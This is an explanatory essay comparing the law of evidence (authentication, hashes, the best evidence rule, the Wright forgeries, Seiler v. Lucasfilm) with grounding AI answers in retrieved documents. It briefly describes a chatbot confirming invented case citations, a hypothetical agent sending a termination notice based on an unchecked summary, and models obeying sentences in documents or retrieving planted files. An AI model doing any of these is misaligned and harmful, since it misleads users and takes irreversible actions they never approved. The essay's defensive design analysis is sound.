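# What the Law of Evidence Can Teach About Grounding AI Answers in Documents

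## How courts and AI systems come to rely on documents

The law of evidence is the set of rules that control what a court may consider when it decides disputed facts. Much of it concerns documents and secondhand reports: whether a letter is genuine, whether a witness may repeat what someone else told her, whether a party must produce a contract or may simply describe it. Developers of AI systems now face similar problems. Instead of relying only on what a model learned in training, many assistants search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find, which developers call grounding. Agents, AI systems that take a series of actions by calling tools such as search engines, databases and email, also act on what the documents contain.

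Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence for the United States federal courts in 1975, and Congress and the Supreme Court have amended them many times since. The text in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) fills only about thirty pages, most of which deal with particular ways evidence can mislead.

### The trial

In common-law legal systems, which grew out of England's, the opposing parties in a trial supply the evidence. The party offering an item is its proponent, and the other party is its opponent. These roles change from item to item. A supplier suing a customer is the proponent of its own invoices and the opponent of the customer's emails complaining about late deliveries. The fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting without one, decides what happened. The judge acts as gatekeeper and rules on what the fact-finder may consider.

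Under Rule 402, courts admit relevant evidence unless some other law excludes it. Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The judge may still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. Judges mostly do not look for defects themselves. An opponent has to object in time and give a specific ground, and one who stays silent usually loses the right to complain on appeal unless the error is plain.

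Admissibility is whether the fact-finder may consider an item of evidence, and weight is how much the item should count once admitted. A party who fails to keep an item out can still dispute its weight, since Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to show the jury why an admitted item deserves little belief. The judge must, as far as practicable, keep the jury from hearing of excluded items by any route, partly because jurors may be unable to discount what they have already heard. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both admissibility and weight, and will often have read the evidence she excludes.

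### Two standards for preliminary facts

Whether evidence is admissible often depends on what lawyers call preliminary facts, such as whether an alleged expert is a qualified physician or whether a stranger was present while a client talked to her attorney. Both examples come from the notes of the committee that drafted the Rules, which appear in the United States Code's *Rule 104* (2010). Rule 104 divides the job of deciding these facts between judge and jury.

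The judge decides most of them under Rule 104(a), and the party offering the evidence must show that the fact is more likely than not. The rule's text doesn't state this standard, but the U.S. Supreme Court set it in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), which requires a "preponderance" of the evidence, meaning anything better than an even chance. The standard is the same whatever the burden of proof on the main issue, so a prosecutor who must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt needs to meet only this lower standard on admissibility. The judge may consider nearly anything, including inadmissible material and the disputed item itself. Only the rules on privilege, which protect confidences such as those between lawyer and client, still apply.

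Rule 104(b) covers a narrower group of facts, those on which an item's relevance depends. The drafters' example is a letter that purports to come from a man called Y and contains an admission. The letter proves nothing against Y unless he wrote or authorized it. The judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that he did. If there is, the letter goes to the jury, which then decides the question itself.

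The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Huddleston had sold blank videocassettes from a stolen shipment, and the only real dispute was whether he knew they were stolen. Prosecutors called a record store owner, who testified that Huddleston had earlier offered him new televisions at $28 apiece and talked of getting thousands more. On the prosecution's theory, the testimony was relevant to Huddleston's knowledge only if the televisions were also stolen, which nobody had proved directly. Huddleston argued that the judge should first have found the theft more likely than not. The Court unanimously disagreed. Under Rule 104(b), the judge considers all the evidence and decides whether the jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance, but "neither weighs credibility nor makes a finding." The price, the quantity, the missing bill of sale and Huddleston's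 other dealings in stolen goods from the same source were together enough for a jury to find that the televisions were stolen.

The two standards can lead to different rulings on the same letter. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Y wrote it, but sees that reasonable jurors could put the chance at 60 percent. Under Rule 104(b), she must let the jury consider the letter. If the question fell under Rule 104(a), she would exclude the letter based on her own estimate.

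A note to North Dakota's version of the rule, published by North Dakota Courts, gives a good reason to trust the jury with facts that determine relevance: jurors who conclude that the condition fails will probably see for themselves that the evidence is worthless. They would have no natural reason to set aside a privileged conversation, because what a client told her lawyer may be excellent proof, and the law excludes it for the sake of something other than accuracy. The State Bar of Michigan divides that state's matching rule in the same way, with questions of policy for the judge under part (a) and questions of relevance under part (b).

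Some courts have applied the lenient test to requirements that call for the strict one, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the Rules. It wants to write the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 104(a) and drop the idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), arguing that all relevance depends on some condition. Trial judges would ask of any evidence whether the fact-finder could reasonably find it relevant. The two levels of proof would remain. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

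### A question about a contract

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her company's AI assistant whether the company may end its contract with a supplier early. The company signed the contract eighteen months ago for a term of five years. The assistant has access to four things:

- The signed contract, a forty-page PDF. Clause 14 lets the company terminate on ninety days' written notice. Clause 22, many pages later, provides that clause 14 has no effect until two years after signing.
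- An email from an employee who sat in on the negotiations, telling a colleague that the company can get out on ninety days' notice.
- A summary of the contract by another AI system, with a row reading "Early termination: yes, 90 days." Nobody recorded whether that system worked from the contract, the email or both.
- A web page with the supplier's standard terms, under which customers cannot leave early at all.

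The right answer is "not for another six months." Only the contract supports it, and a reader has to find both clauses to see that. The email and the summary leave out the same condition, and nobody can now trace why the summary does. The web page describes a different agreement.

### From query to citation

A language model without access to documents would have to answer the manager from its training, which did not include her contract. Even when the training data includes the relevant text, the model keeps statistical patterns and loses the link to particular sources. Zhang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compares this to a compressed video in which a distant car is still visible but its license plate is not. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. They had asked ChatGPT to check the citations,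 and it had confirmed them.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Meta proposed it in 2020. The work begins before anyone asks a question: the system splits each document into passages, often a paragraph long, and a separate model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to more than a thousand entries. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the manager types her query, the system converts it in the same way and scores every passage *p* against the query *q* by the cosine of the angle between them:

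similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Scores run from −1 to 1. With two entries per list, a query at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, against a passage at (4, 3), and 0 against a passage at (4, −3).

The retrieval system then selects the highest-scoring passages, sometimes only those above a threshold such as 0.8. It copies them into the context window, the text a model can process at one time, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time and cites the passages.

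The score measures only similarity of meaning. It does not account for who wrote a passage, whether it is genuine or whether a later document replaced it. The employee's email may well outscore the contract because its everyday wording is close to the manager's. Clause 22 is at an even greater disadvantage if it reads "Clause 14 shall have no effect before the second anniversary of signing," because it never mentions termination and splitting has separated it from the clause it limits. In courtroom terms, retrieval is a rough test of relevance, which is only the first step in evidence law. An ordinary RAG system also has no opponent with a reason to point out that the email is hearsay or that the excerpt stops too soon. Designers can add filters and checks for these problems, but they have to decide on them in advance.

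Errors can also arise during generation. The instruction is only more text in the input. It makes a grounded answer more likely, but what the model absorbed in training still influences each word, and the basic design has no step that compares the finished sentence with the passage. Zhang therefore overstates the instruction's effect in writing that it forces every sentence either to rest on a retrieved passage or to admit ignorance. Citations need two separate tests. Citation support is whether the passage backs the claim. Citation faithfulness is whether the model derived the claim from that passage or attached the citation afterwards. For example, a model might produce "ninety days" because that figure is common in commercial contracts, then cite clause 14, which also says ninety days. That citation has support but lacks faithfulness, and the same habit would produce an error on a contract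 with a sixty-day clause.

### When the system acts

To set up an agent, the developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For example, the call might request a search of the company's files for the supplier's name. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the tool result to the context window. The model then processes the whole window again and generates either another call or a final answer. This loop repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit on steps.

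In the contract example, the search might return all four items. The agent opens the AI summary because it is the shortest, drafts a notice of termination based on one row in a table, and emails it. Once the notice is sent, the company may be in breach. In a trial, a judge can admit an item on the condition that its foundation is established later. If it never is, she tells the jury to disregard the item before they reach a verdict. An agent that acts before finishing its inquiry has no similar chance to correct a mistake unless a designer builds one in, for example by requiring a person to approve anything that leaves the company.

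The loop also puts the manager's request, the contract, a stranger's web page and the output of a database into the same context window as text. The model can then follow a sentence in a document as if it were a command.

### Two different questions about AI and evidence

Evidence scholars and judges have written a good deal about AI lately, mostly about how courts should treat AI output that a party offers as evidence. For example, a prosecutor might offer a facial recognition match through a technician who ran the program but knows nothing about how it works. The advisory committee drafted a new Rule 707 for such cases and published it in August 2025. The rule would have held machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. Furman reports that comments were mixed. Some thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties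 Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft so that the proponent would ordinarily need an expert, and held it back so that technology specialists could examine it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, an October 2026 symposium was to consider whether courts need the rule.

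What evidence rules suggest for the design of AI systems is a separate question from whether a court would admit their output, though the two are easily confused. The design question applies to the manager's assistant even though the assistant's answer will probably never be used in court. The Nora Foundation's *An Engineer's Tour of the Federal Rules of Evidence* turns legal doctrine into five questions for software engineers, on authenticity, originals, hearsay, reliability and disclosure, and matches each to a field in a record format that the foundation promotes. It uses evidence law as a design guide, but the goal is still to get the output admitted in court. For most assistants the goal is a correct answer, and a legal rule is worth borrowing only if the problem it addresses also occurs in AI systems.

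Everything below concerns the design question. The courtroom debate is relevant where judges have had to consider carefully what makes a machine's output worth relying on. For example, the committee's note to draft Rule 707 distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A certificate that a computer record is authentic does not show that the information in it is correct. Similarly, a perfect log could establish that the other AI system produced exactly the table in the contract summary, but the row on early termination would still be wrong.

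## Authentication: is the document what it claims to be?

Before a court considers a document's contents, Rule 901(a) requires the party offering it to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what that party claims it is. This is the lenient Rule 104(b) standard from *Huddleston*, and most documents meet it easily.

Whether a document is authentic depends on what someone claims it is. The supplier's web page in the contract example is authentic if the manager offers it as the supplier's standard terms, but not if she offers it as the contract her company signed. An authentic document can still be wrong, as the employee's email about ninety days' notice is.

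### Ways to authenticate a document

Rule 901(b) gives examples of ways to authenticate a document, and a proponent can use any of them or another method that works. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge. The person who signed the supplier contract can look through the forty pages and testify that this is what she signed.

Without such a witness, a document's distinctive characteristics, such as its appearance, contents and style, may be enough to authenticate it when taken together with the circumstances. The drafters had in mind a letter that contains facts only one person was likely to know, or that plainly answers an earlier letter. A court would probably admit an unsigned email from the supplier's usual address that mentions a price the parties agreed by telephone an hour before, but it might also admit a fake written by someone who had listened to the call.

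Lawyers usually authenticate things that look alike by proving the chain of custody. A prosecutor with a bag of white powder calls the people who held it between the arrest and the laboratory, to show that nobody switched or altered it. A small gap in the chain usually affects how much weight the evidence gets, rather than whether the court admits it. Digital files raise the same worry, since anyone with access can change one without leaving a visible mark.

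Rule 902 treats some items as self-authenticating, which means they need no outside evidence of authenticity. Its list includes sealed public records, newspapers, official publications, notarized documents and trade labels. Labels are on the list because of decisions such as one from Maine in 1954, which held that the words "Green Giant" on a can of peas did not show who had packed it. Tribal records are not on the list, and prosecutors have failed to prove that a defendant or victim was Indian because they could not get the records admitted another way. Furman reports that the advisory committee wants to add federally recognized tribes. *Trust but Verify*, a law review article, argues for removing official publications, newspapers and trade labels, because nobody has to vouch for the particular copy and forgery has become easy.

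Two rules added in 2017 let a written certificate replace a technician's testimony about electronic evidence. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* reproduces their text. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an accurate electronic process and is closely tied to Rule 901(b)(9) on machine processes. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file if the copy is authenticated by a process of "digital identification", which in practice nearly always means comparing hash values.

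### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, but changing one comma flips about half the bits in an unpredictable pattern. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or roughly 10⁷⁷, so an altered copy has practically no chance of matching the original by accident, and nobody knows a feasible way to deliberately create two different files with the same value.

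Suppose the company computed the hash of the signed PDF on the day of signing and stored the hash where users of the file cannot edit it. If the company computes the hash again eighteen months later and the values match, the file has not changed since the first calculation. The values will also match if someone swapped a page before the first calculation. A match does not show who wrote the contract, who signed it or whether anything in it is true. A mismatch does not prove tampering, because saving a PDF again may change its hash without changing a word.

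RAG adds another gap because the hash of the PDF does not cover the passages the model receives. Software extracts those passages from the PDF, sometimes after converting a scan into text. If it drops the word "no" from "shall have no effect" in clause 22, the PDF will still pass the hash check.

A digital signature adds evidence of who signed a file. The signer uses a private key, a secret number, to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show that the signer was the key's rightful holder or that the file's contents are true.

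An open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a file. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), software verifies the record by confirming that the hash in it matches the file, then that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority. A screenshot, an upload to a social platform or deliberate removal separates the record from the content. Since honest users do these things every day, a missing record is weak evidence of forgery.

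### The Wright forgeries

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and gave the English High Court many old-looking documents to prove it. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the court to declare that he was not. After a six-week trial, Mellor (2024) found in *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Wright* that Wright had lied repeatedly, mostly about documents he had forged. The judgment runs to 1,736 paragraphs, according to *Written judgment delivered in COPA v Wright trial* by Bird & Bird, COPA's solicitors.

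Many of these documents would probably have reached an American jury under the lenient standard of Rule 901(a). Wright claimed to be a witness with knowledge. He could have testified that he typed a draft in 2008, and the judge would not have decided whether he was lying. Because he knew Bitcoin's history, he could also have made the documents' contents plausible.

Much of the evidence that exposed Wright was detail that an ordinary reader never sees. He presented files written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, as the source of the Bitcoin White Paper, the 2008 document that introduced Bitcoin. Under the heading "Impossibility," Mellor discussed features in those files, including a library for drawing arrowheads, that did not exist when Wright claimed to have written the files. Other parts of the judgment cover metadata, text formatting and images, and the court had control copies of the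 real White Paper for comparison. The first report by COPA's forensic expert ran to about 970 pages with appendices, and he served five more reports.

Even this court had to limit how many forgery allegations it examined. Wright's lawyers estimated that COPA was trying to add about 400 to its case, and the judge allowed 50 to keep the trial manageable.

A digital signature could have supported Wright's claim to be Satoshi better than any of his documents. Signing a new message with one of Satoshi's early private keys would have been strong evidence. Wright said he had destroyed the drive he needed to access them. He had published a supposed proof in 2016, but anybody could have copied its signature from Bitcoin's public transaction record.

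An ordinary RAG system would probably not have caught him, because it converts documents to plain text before the model processes them, which removes the fonts, editing times and software traces.

COPA could contest the documents because it suspected them and had the money to investigate. Hopkins and Carvalho (2026) explain in *Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI* that, under rule 32.19 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, a party is otherwise taken to admit the authenticity of a document disclosed to it unless it serves notice requiring proof. The notice is due by the deadline for witness statements or within seven days of disclosure, whichever is later. They attribute this default to the rarity of forgery, the skill and time it used to take, and the penalties for getting caught. Anyone with a smartphone can now make a convincing fake in minutes or hours. They still think few litigators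 would give up the default, because proving every document would be disproportionate in nearly every case.

### The draft rule on AI fabrications

The US advisory committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for items that a party says generative AI fabricated in whole or in part. Under the draft, the opponent must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. If the opponent does so, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. This is the Rule 104(a) standard, which is stricter than the Rule 104(b) standard that would otherwise apply. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

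Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, gave an example at its May 2026 meeting. Under the present rule, a proponent facing a credible claim that a video is fake can call a witness who recognizes the people in it, and the video goes to the jury. The draft would ordinarily require more than that testimony, because a good fake would look just as familiar to the witness.

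The first step is meant to limit the "liar's dividend," a dishonest party's ability to dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes guidance to Canadian judges on the same danger. It refers to *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims of tampering with police body-camera footage.

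The draft does not directly address the broader version, in which a lawyer suggests to jurors that they can no longer trust any recording. Furman includes a draft note that leaves this to judges' existing powers and cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019). In that case, an appeals court approved a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake a text message. Nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

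At the meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could ever produce evidence of fabrication if AI fakes are undetectable. OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Capra pointed to circumstances such as the device a file came from or its placement among genuine items. Furman suggested that a defendant might need only a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video, which would make the opponent's first step fairly easy. Some members doubted that AI forgeries differ enough from older ones to need a separate rule. The draft rule would not cover forgeries made with ordinary software, such as Wright's typesetting files.

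Few federal judges have faced a deepfake challenge so far. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45 percent) replied, of whom only 15 had dealt with one. Of the rest, 82 percent said they would want some initial showing before considering such a challenge. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

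### Whether people can tell

Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a test of the assumption that judges and jurors can recognize a fake. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did worse than chance by a modest but statistically significant margin.

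Participants' accuracy in telling genuine material from synthetic was at chance for images and audio and below chance for video and text. They too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. Legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately.

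People guessing at random would get about half the items right, so these participants, who scored below chance, seem to have relied on misleading cues. They also rejected real writing without any lawyer urging them to, which suggests that the doubt behind the liar's dividend may arise with little prompting.

The findings weaken Capra's argument that trial judges, who see many cases, would become better at deciding such claims than jurors. They weaken the draft itself less, because a judge holding an inquiry would have more evidence than the item alone, including testimony about where the file came from and who handled it. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier want courts to make technical screening, provenance, chain of custody and expert help routine in these inquiries, without treating any one tool as decisive. They would also let an opponent trigger an inquiry by showing a "specific, articulable basis"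 for suspecting AI, which is less than the draft demands.

### Sources that do not exist

The best-documented authentication failure among AI systems is the invented citation. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* ordered the lawyers to file copies of the cases they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Reading the copies could not settle whether the cases were real, so it took a search of the real court records. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

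Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the main tally of court decisions about such material. It stood at an estimated 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and at 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

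Some of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on October 10, which means the database grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases are listed for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older. The third-quarter figure could still rise.

The tally is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. It also gives little idea of whether retrieval helps, because 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified." For legal research products that use RAG, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. Those products are now old, and the rates include cases where a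 real source was cited for a claim it did not support. But in April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's research assistant CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of hallucination remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

The British count is smaller, with 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Soon afterwards, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a precedent that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). An AI answer on a search page may not be based on any real source.

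This failure is easy to check for. Hicks describes a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener, a free collection of court records, and flags any it cannot find. The tool won't catch a real case that is cited for the wrong point or that a later court set aside, so someone still has to read the case and check its history. A RAG system can run an even simpler test, because it has a list of the passages it retrieved and ordinary software can reject a citation to anything else.

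### Impostor pages and planted documents

Checking that a page exists does not catch an impostor. Someone can copy a supplier's logo and layout, publish altered terms at a similar web address, and wait for a search engine to pick up the page. A careful person might notice the address, but the model can't if the system passes it only the text. Designers can keep the address and compare it with a list of official ones. This is safer than trusting a familiar name, as Rule 902 does with a newspaper's masthead or a label on a can. The comparison will not help with pages that are authentic but written to influence AI answers.

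A planted document is a false file in the collection the assistant searches. Anyone who can add to a shared drive or company wiki may be able to plant one. Whoever plants it can word it to match a likely question, so a similarity search may rank it above the real contract.

Hopkins and Carvalho worry that a litigant could hide a forgery among hundreds of thousands of documents, where the other side may not find it in time. A forgery in a large knowledge base is also hard for the people who maintain it to find, but retrieval will deliver it to a user who asks a matching question. Checking the file's chain of custody (who added it, from which account, and whether it has changed since) is more useful here than reading it closely. A hash taken at upload detects later tampering, but a file that was already false when uploaded will still match its hash.

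### Whether the two steps would suit a retrieval system

Default acceptance makes sense for a well-kept contract archive. Few people can add to it, each addition is logged under the name of the person who made it, and an employee who forges a contract risks dismissal. Those conditions resemble the ones behind the English default. On the open web, anyone can publish, a false page takes almost no money or effort to make, and its author may never face a penalty. An AI system that searches both should not presume that web pages are authentic just because it presumes this of documents in the archive.

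In court, the opposing party challenges a document's authenticity, but a retrieval system has to look for warning signs itself. These include a web address that does not belong to the organization named on the page, a contract dated last year in a file created last week, or a hash that differs from that of the registered copy. Software can easily run these checks on every document. An allegation without evidence should carry as little weight as it does in the draft. Otherwise, a supplier could make its customer's assistant disregard the real contract by sending an email that calls it a forgery.

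The draft's trigger is probably too demanding, though. In a collection of 10,000 documents, 10 of them planted, a check that flags 80 percent of planted documents and 1 percent of genuine ones would flag 8 planted documents and about 100 genuine ones. Each flagged document would then have only about a 7 percent chance of being planted. On that evidence alone, no reasonable person could find fabrication more likely than not, so the draft would allow no inquiry, even though 8 of the 10 planted documents had been flagged. The lower trigger that Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose suits software better, because checking a flagged document might just mean fetching the official copy, while a court would need a hearing and perhaps an expert. Deleting every flagged document would be a mistake, since it would remove about 100 genuine ones.

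The standard at the second step is too low for some uses. Based on the flag alone, each of those documents is still 93 percent likely to be genuine and would pass a more-likely-than-not test. That may be acceptable for an answer the manager will check against the contract herself, but it is a poor basis for an agent to send a notice of termination. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest thresholds for military decisions that rise with the possible harm, from 0.70 for reversible responses without physical force to 0.95 for attacks in populated areas. The numbers are only proposals, but a similar scale would let an assistant quote a contract that is probably genuine while requiring a person to confirm it before an agent ends the agreement.

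## Originals: proving what a document says by producing it

A party that has shown a contract is genuine must still prove what the contract provides. The employee who sat in on the supplier negotiations might offer to do this from memory. If the supplier objected, a US court would ordinarily stop her, because Rule 1002 requires the original of a writing, recording or photograph to prove its content unless another rule or a federal statute makes an exception. Lawyers usually call this the best evidence rule, which is misleading because the rule does not require a party to offer its best evidence on every point. The legal scholar Dale Nance has argued, however, that a broader principle of that kind runs through evidence law.

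### Contents and events

The rule applies only when someone is trying to prove what a document contains. It does not cover a fact merely because somebody wrote it down. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* use payment as an example. Someone who paid can testify that she did without producing the receipt, but if she wants to use the receipt to prove payment, she has to produce it.

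A conversation is an event, so the employee could testify that the supplier's negotiator talked about ninety days' notice, subject to the hearsay rule, but she could not testify that clause 14 provides for ninety days.

Most photographs also fall outside the rule. A witness usually confirms that the picture shows a scene she remembers, so it only illustrates her testimony. The rule applies when the picture is itself the proof, as with an X-ray or an automatic camera's photograph of a bank robber.

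Questions to an AI assistant divide in much the same way. "Has the supplier been delivering late?" is about events, so delivery logs, emails and a warehouse manager's recollection could all help answer it. "May we end the contract early?" depends on the wording of one document.

### Why exact wording needs the document

According to *Seiler v. Lucasfilm*, a 1987 decision of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the rule dates back to 1700, when parties had few ways to see each other's papers before trial and people copied documents by hand. Requiring the original made it harder to pass off an altered copy or hold back an inconvenient page. But John Henry Wigmore, a leading American evidence scholar, pointed out that preventing fraud could not fully explain the rule, because courts applied it to parties who were plainly honest and did not apply it to physical objects, which people can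 also fake.

The court's modern explanation starts with ordinary error. Copies can be inaccurate or incomplete, few people can recite the precise terms of something they read months ago, and small differences in those terms can have large legal effects. Clause 14 might start the ninety days when the supplier receives the notice, while the employee remembers them as starting when the company sends it. If the letter takes a week to arrive, she will think the period ends a week earlier than it does. If the contract renews automatically during that week, the mistake could cost the company another year's fees.

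The U.S. Code's *Rule 1001. Definitions That Apply to This Article* (2018) acknowledges that the need for the best evidence rule has shrunk because parties exchange documents before trial. It explains that the rule was kept for situations where that exchange works poorly, such as documents held abroad, documents nobody expected, and criminal cases. In England, the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Masquerade Music v Springsteen* (2001) that the rule no longer exists, according to CMS's *Best evidence rule laid to rest*. The court approved the trial judge's decision to admit other evidence of some missing documents, given a reasonable explanation of why the originals were unavailable.

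### Duplicates and excuses

Rule 1001 defines an original broadly. If the company and the supplier each signed a copy of the contract, both copies are originals. Any printout or other readable output of an electronic file is also an original if it accurately reflects the data. A duplicate is a copy made by a process that accurately reproduces the original, such as photocopying. A retyped copy is not a duplicate, even if the typist was careful.

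The same item can be an original or a duplicate, depending on what a party wants to prove. A bank's microfilm is the original when the question is which checks the bank cleared, but a print from that film is a duplicate when the question is what one of those checks said.

Under Rule 1003, courts admit a duplicate as readily as an original, because an accurate mechanical process removes most of the risk of copying errors. They can still require the original if there is a genuine question about its authenticity, or if using the copy would be unfair, for example because it reproduces only part of a document and the rest may qualify that part.

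Rule 1004 excuses a party from producing an original in four situations:

- All the originals are lost or destroyed, and the proponent did not lose or destroy them in bad faith.
- No available court process can obtain one.
- The opponent had the original, knew that its contents would be at issue, and failed to bring it.
- The document is not closely related to a controlling issue. An example is a streetcar ticket that a plaintiff mentions only to show that he was a passenger.

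A party with a valid excuse for not producing the original may use any other admissible evidence of its contents. The rule does not rank a handwritten copy above a witness's memory. The drafters thought a ranking would be too complicated, and expected parties to offer their most convincing proof anyway, since opponents would attack them if they did not. Public records are an exception because removing them from the office that keeps them would be seriously inconvenient. Rule 1005 accepts a copy of a public record without any excuse, but it must be a certified copy or one that a witness has compared with the record, if the party can obtain one with reasonable diligence.

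### The Garthian Striders

Lee Seiler, a graphic artist, sued George Lucas and others over the giant walking machines in the 1980 film *The Empire Strikes Back*. Seiler claimed that the machines copied his creatures, the Garthian Striders, which he said he had published in 1976 and 1977. He could not produce any drawings from those years, only "reconstructions" that he had deposited with the Copyright Office in 1981, after the film came out.

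Seiler wanted to show the jury an enlarged comparison during his lawyer's opening statement, so the trial judge first held a seven-day hearing on whether the reconstructions were admissible. The judge found that Seiler had testified falsely and had destroyed or withheld the originals in bad faith. Seiler therefore could not use the exception for lost originals or prove what they looked like by any other means, and he lost without a trial.

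On appeal, Seiler argued that the rule covered only words and numbers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Rule 1001 also covers their "equivalent", and a copyright claim depends on the details of a drawing much as a contract claim depends on the terms of the contract. Seiler had made the reconstructions four to seven years after the supposed originals, when his memory of their dimensions might have faded. Seeing the film could also have influenced the reconstructions, even if he had not meant it to.

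Seiler also argued that a jury should decide whether the reconstructions were accurate. Under Rule 1008, juries decide that question only after a judge has accepted the excuse for the missing original. His copyright certificate didn't help either, because it covered the reconstructions attached to it, and he had left the form's space for identifying earlier work blank.

A language model that describes a document from its training is in a similar position to Seiler when he reconstructed his drawings. The result may resemble the original, but the rest of the training data has influenced it too, including, for a contract, the usual terms of similar contracts. The court's worry about innocent contamination applies directly, though bad faith has no obvious equivalent here.

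### Citations that do not match their sources

An AI answer with a citation makes two claims, one about the world and one about a document. "China exports a lot of electronics" is true whatever any web page says. Putting a link after that sentence implies that the linked page supports it, and the only way to check is to read the page. Whether a citation supports a sentence is therefore a question about the document's contents, even when a court would let a party prove the underlying fact in other ways.

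Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites sources for its key factual statements but the sources do not support them or do not apply. An answer that cites no sources for those statements is "ungrounded." In their example of a misgrounded answer, a model correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

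Their test is stricter than the usual one in computer science, under which an answer only has to follow the documents the system received. Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant told her correctly that she must wait six months, but cited another customer's contract that contained the same two clauses. A computer scientist could call that answer grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded because the other contract does not govern her company.

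Researchers tested three legal research products that use RAG, along with GPT-4 without documents, on 202 questions. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, and others concerned overturned cases or contained a false premise. The team registered its questions publicly before testing to avoid picking ones that would make the products look bad. People with legal training labeled every answer by hand as correct, incomplete or hallucinated, and a second person agreed with 85 percent of the labels in a sample of 48.

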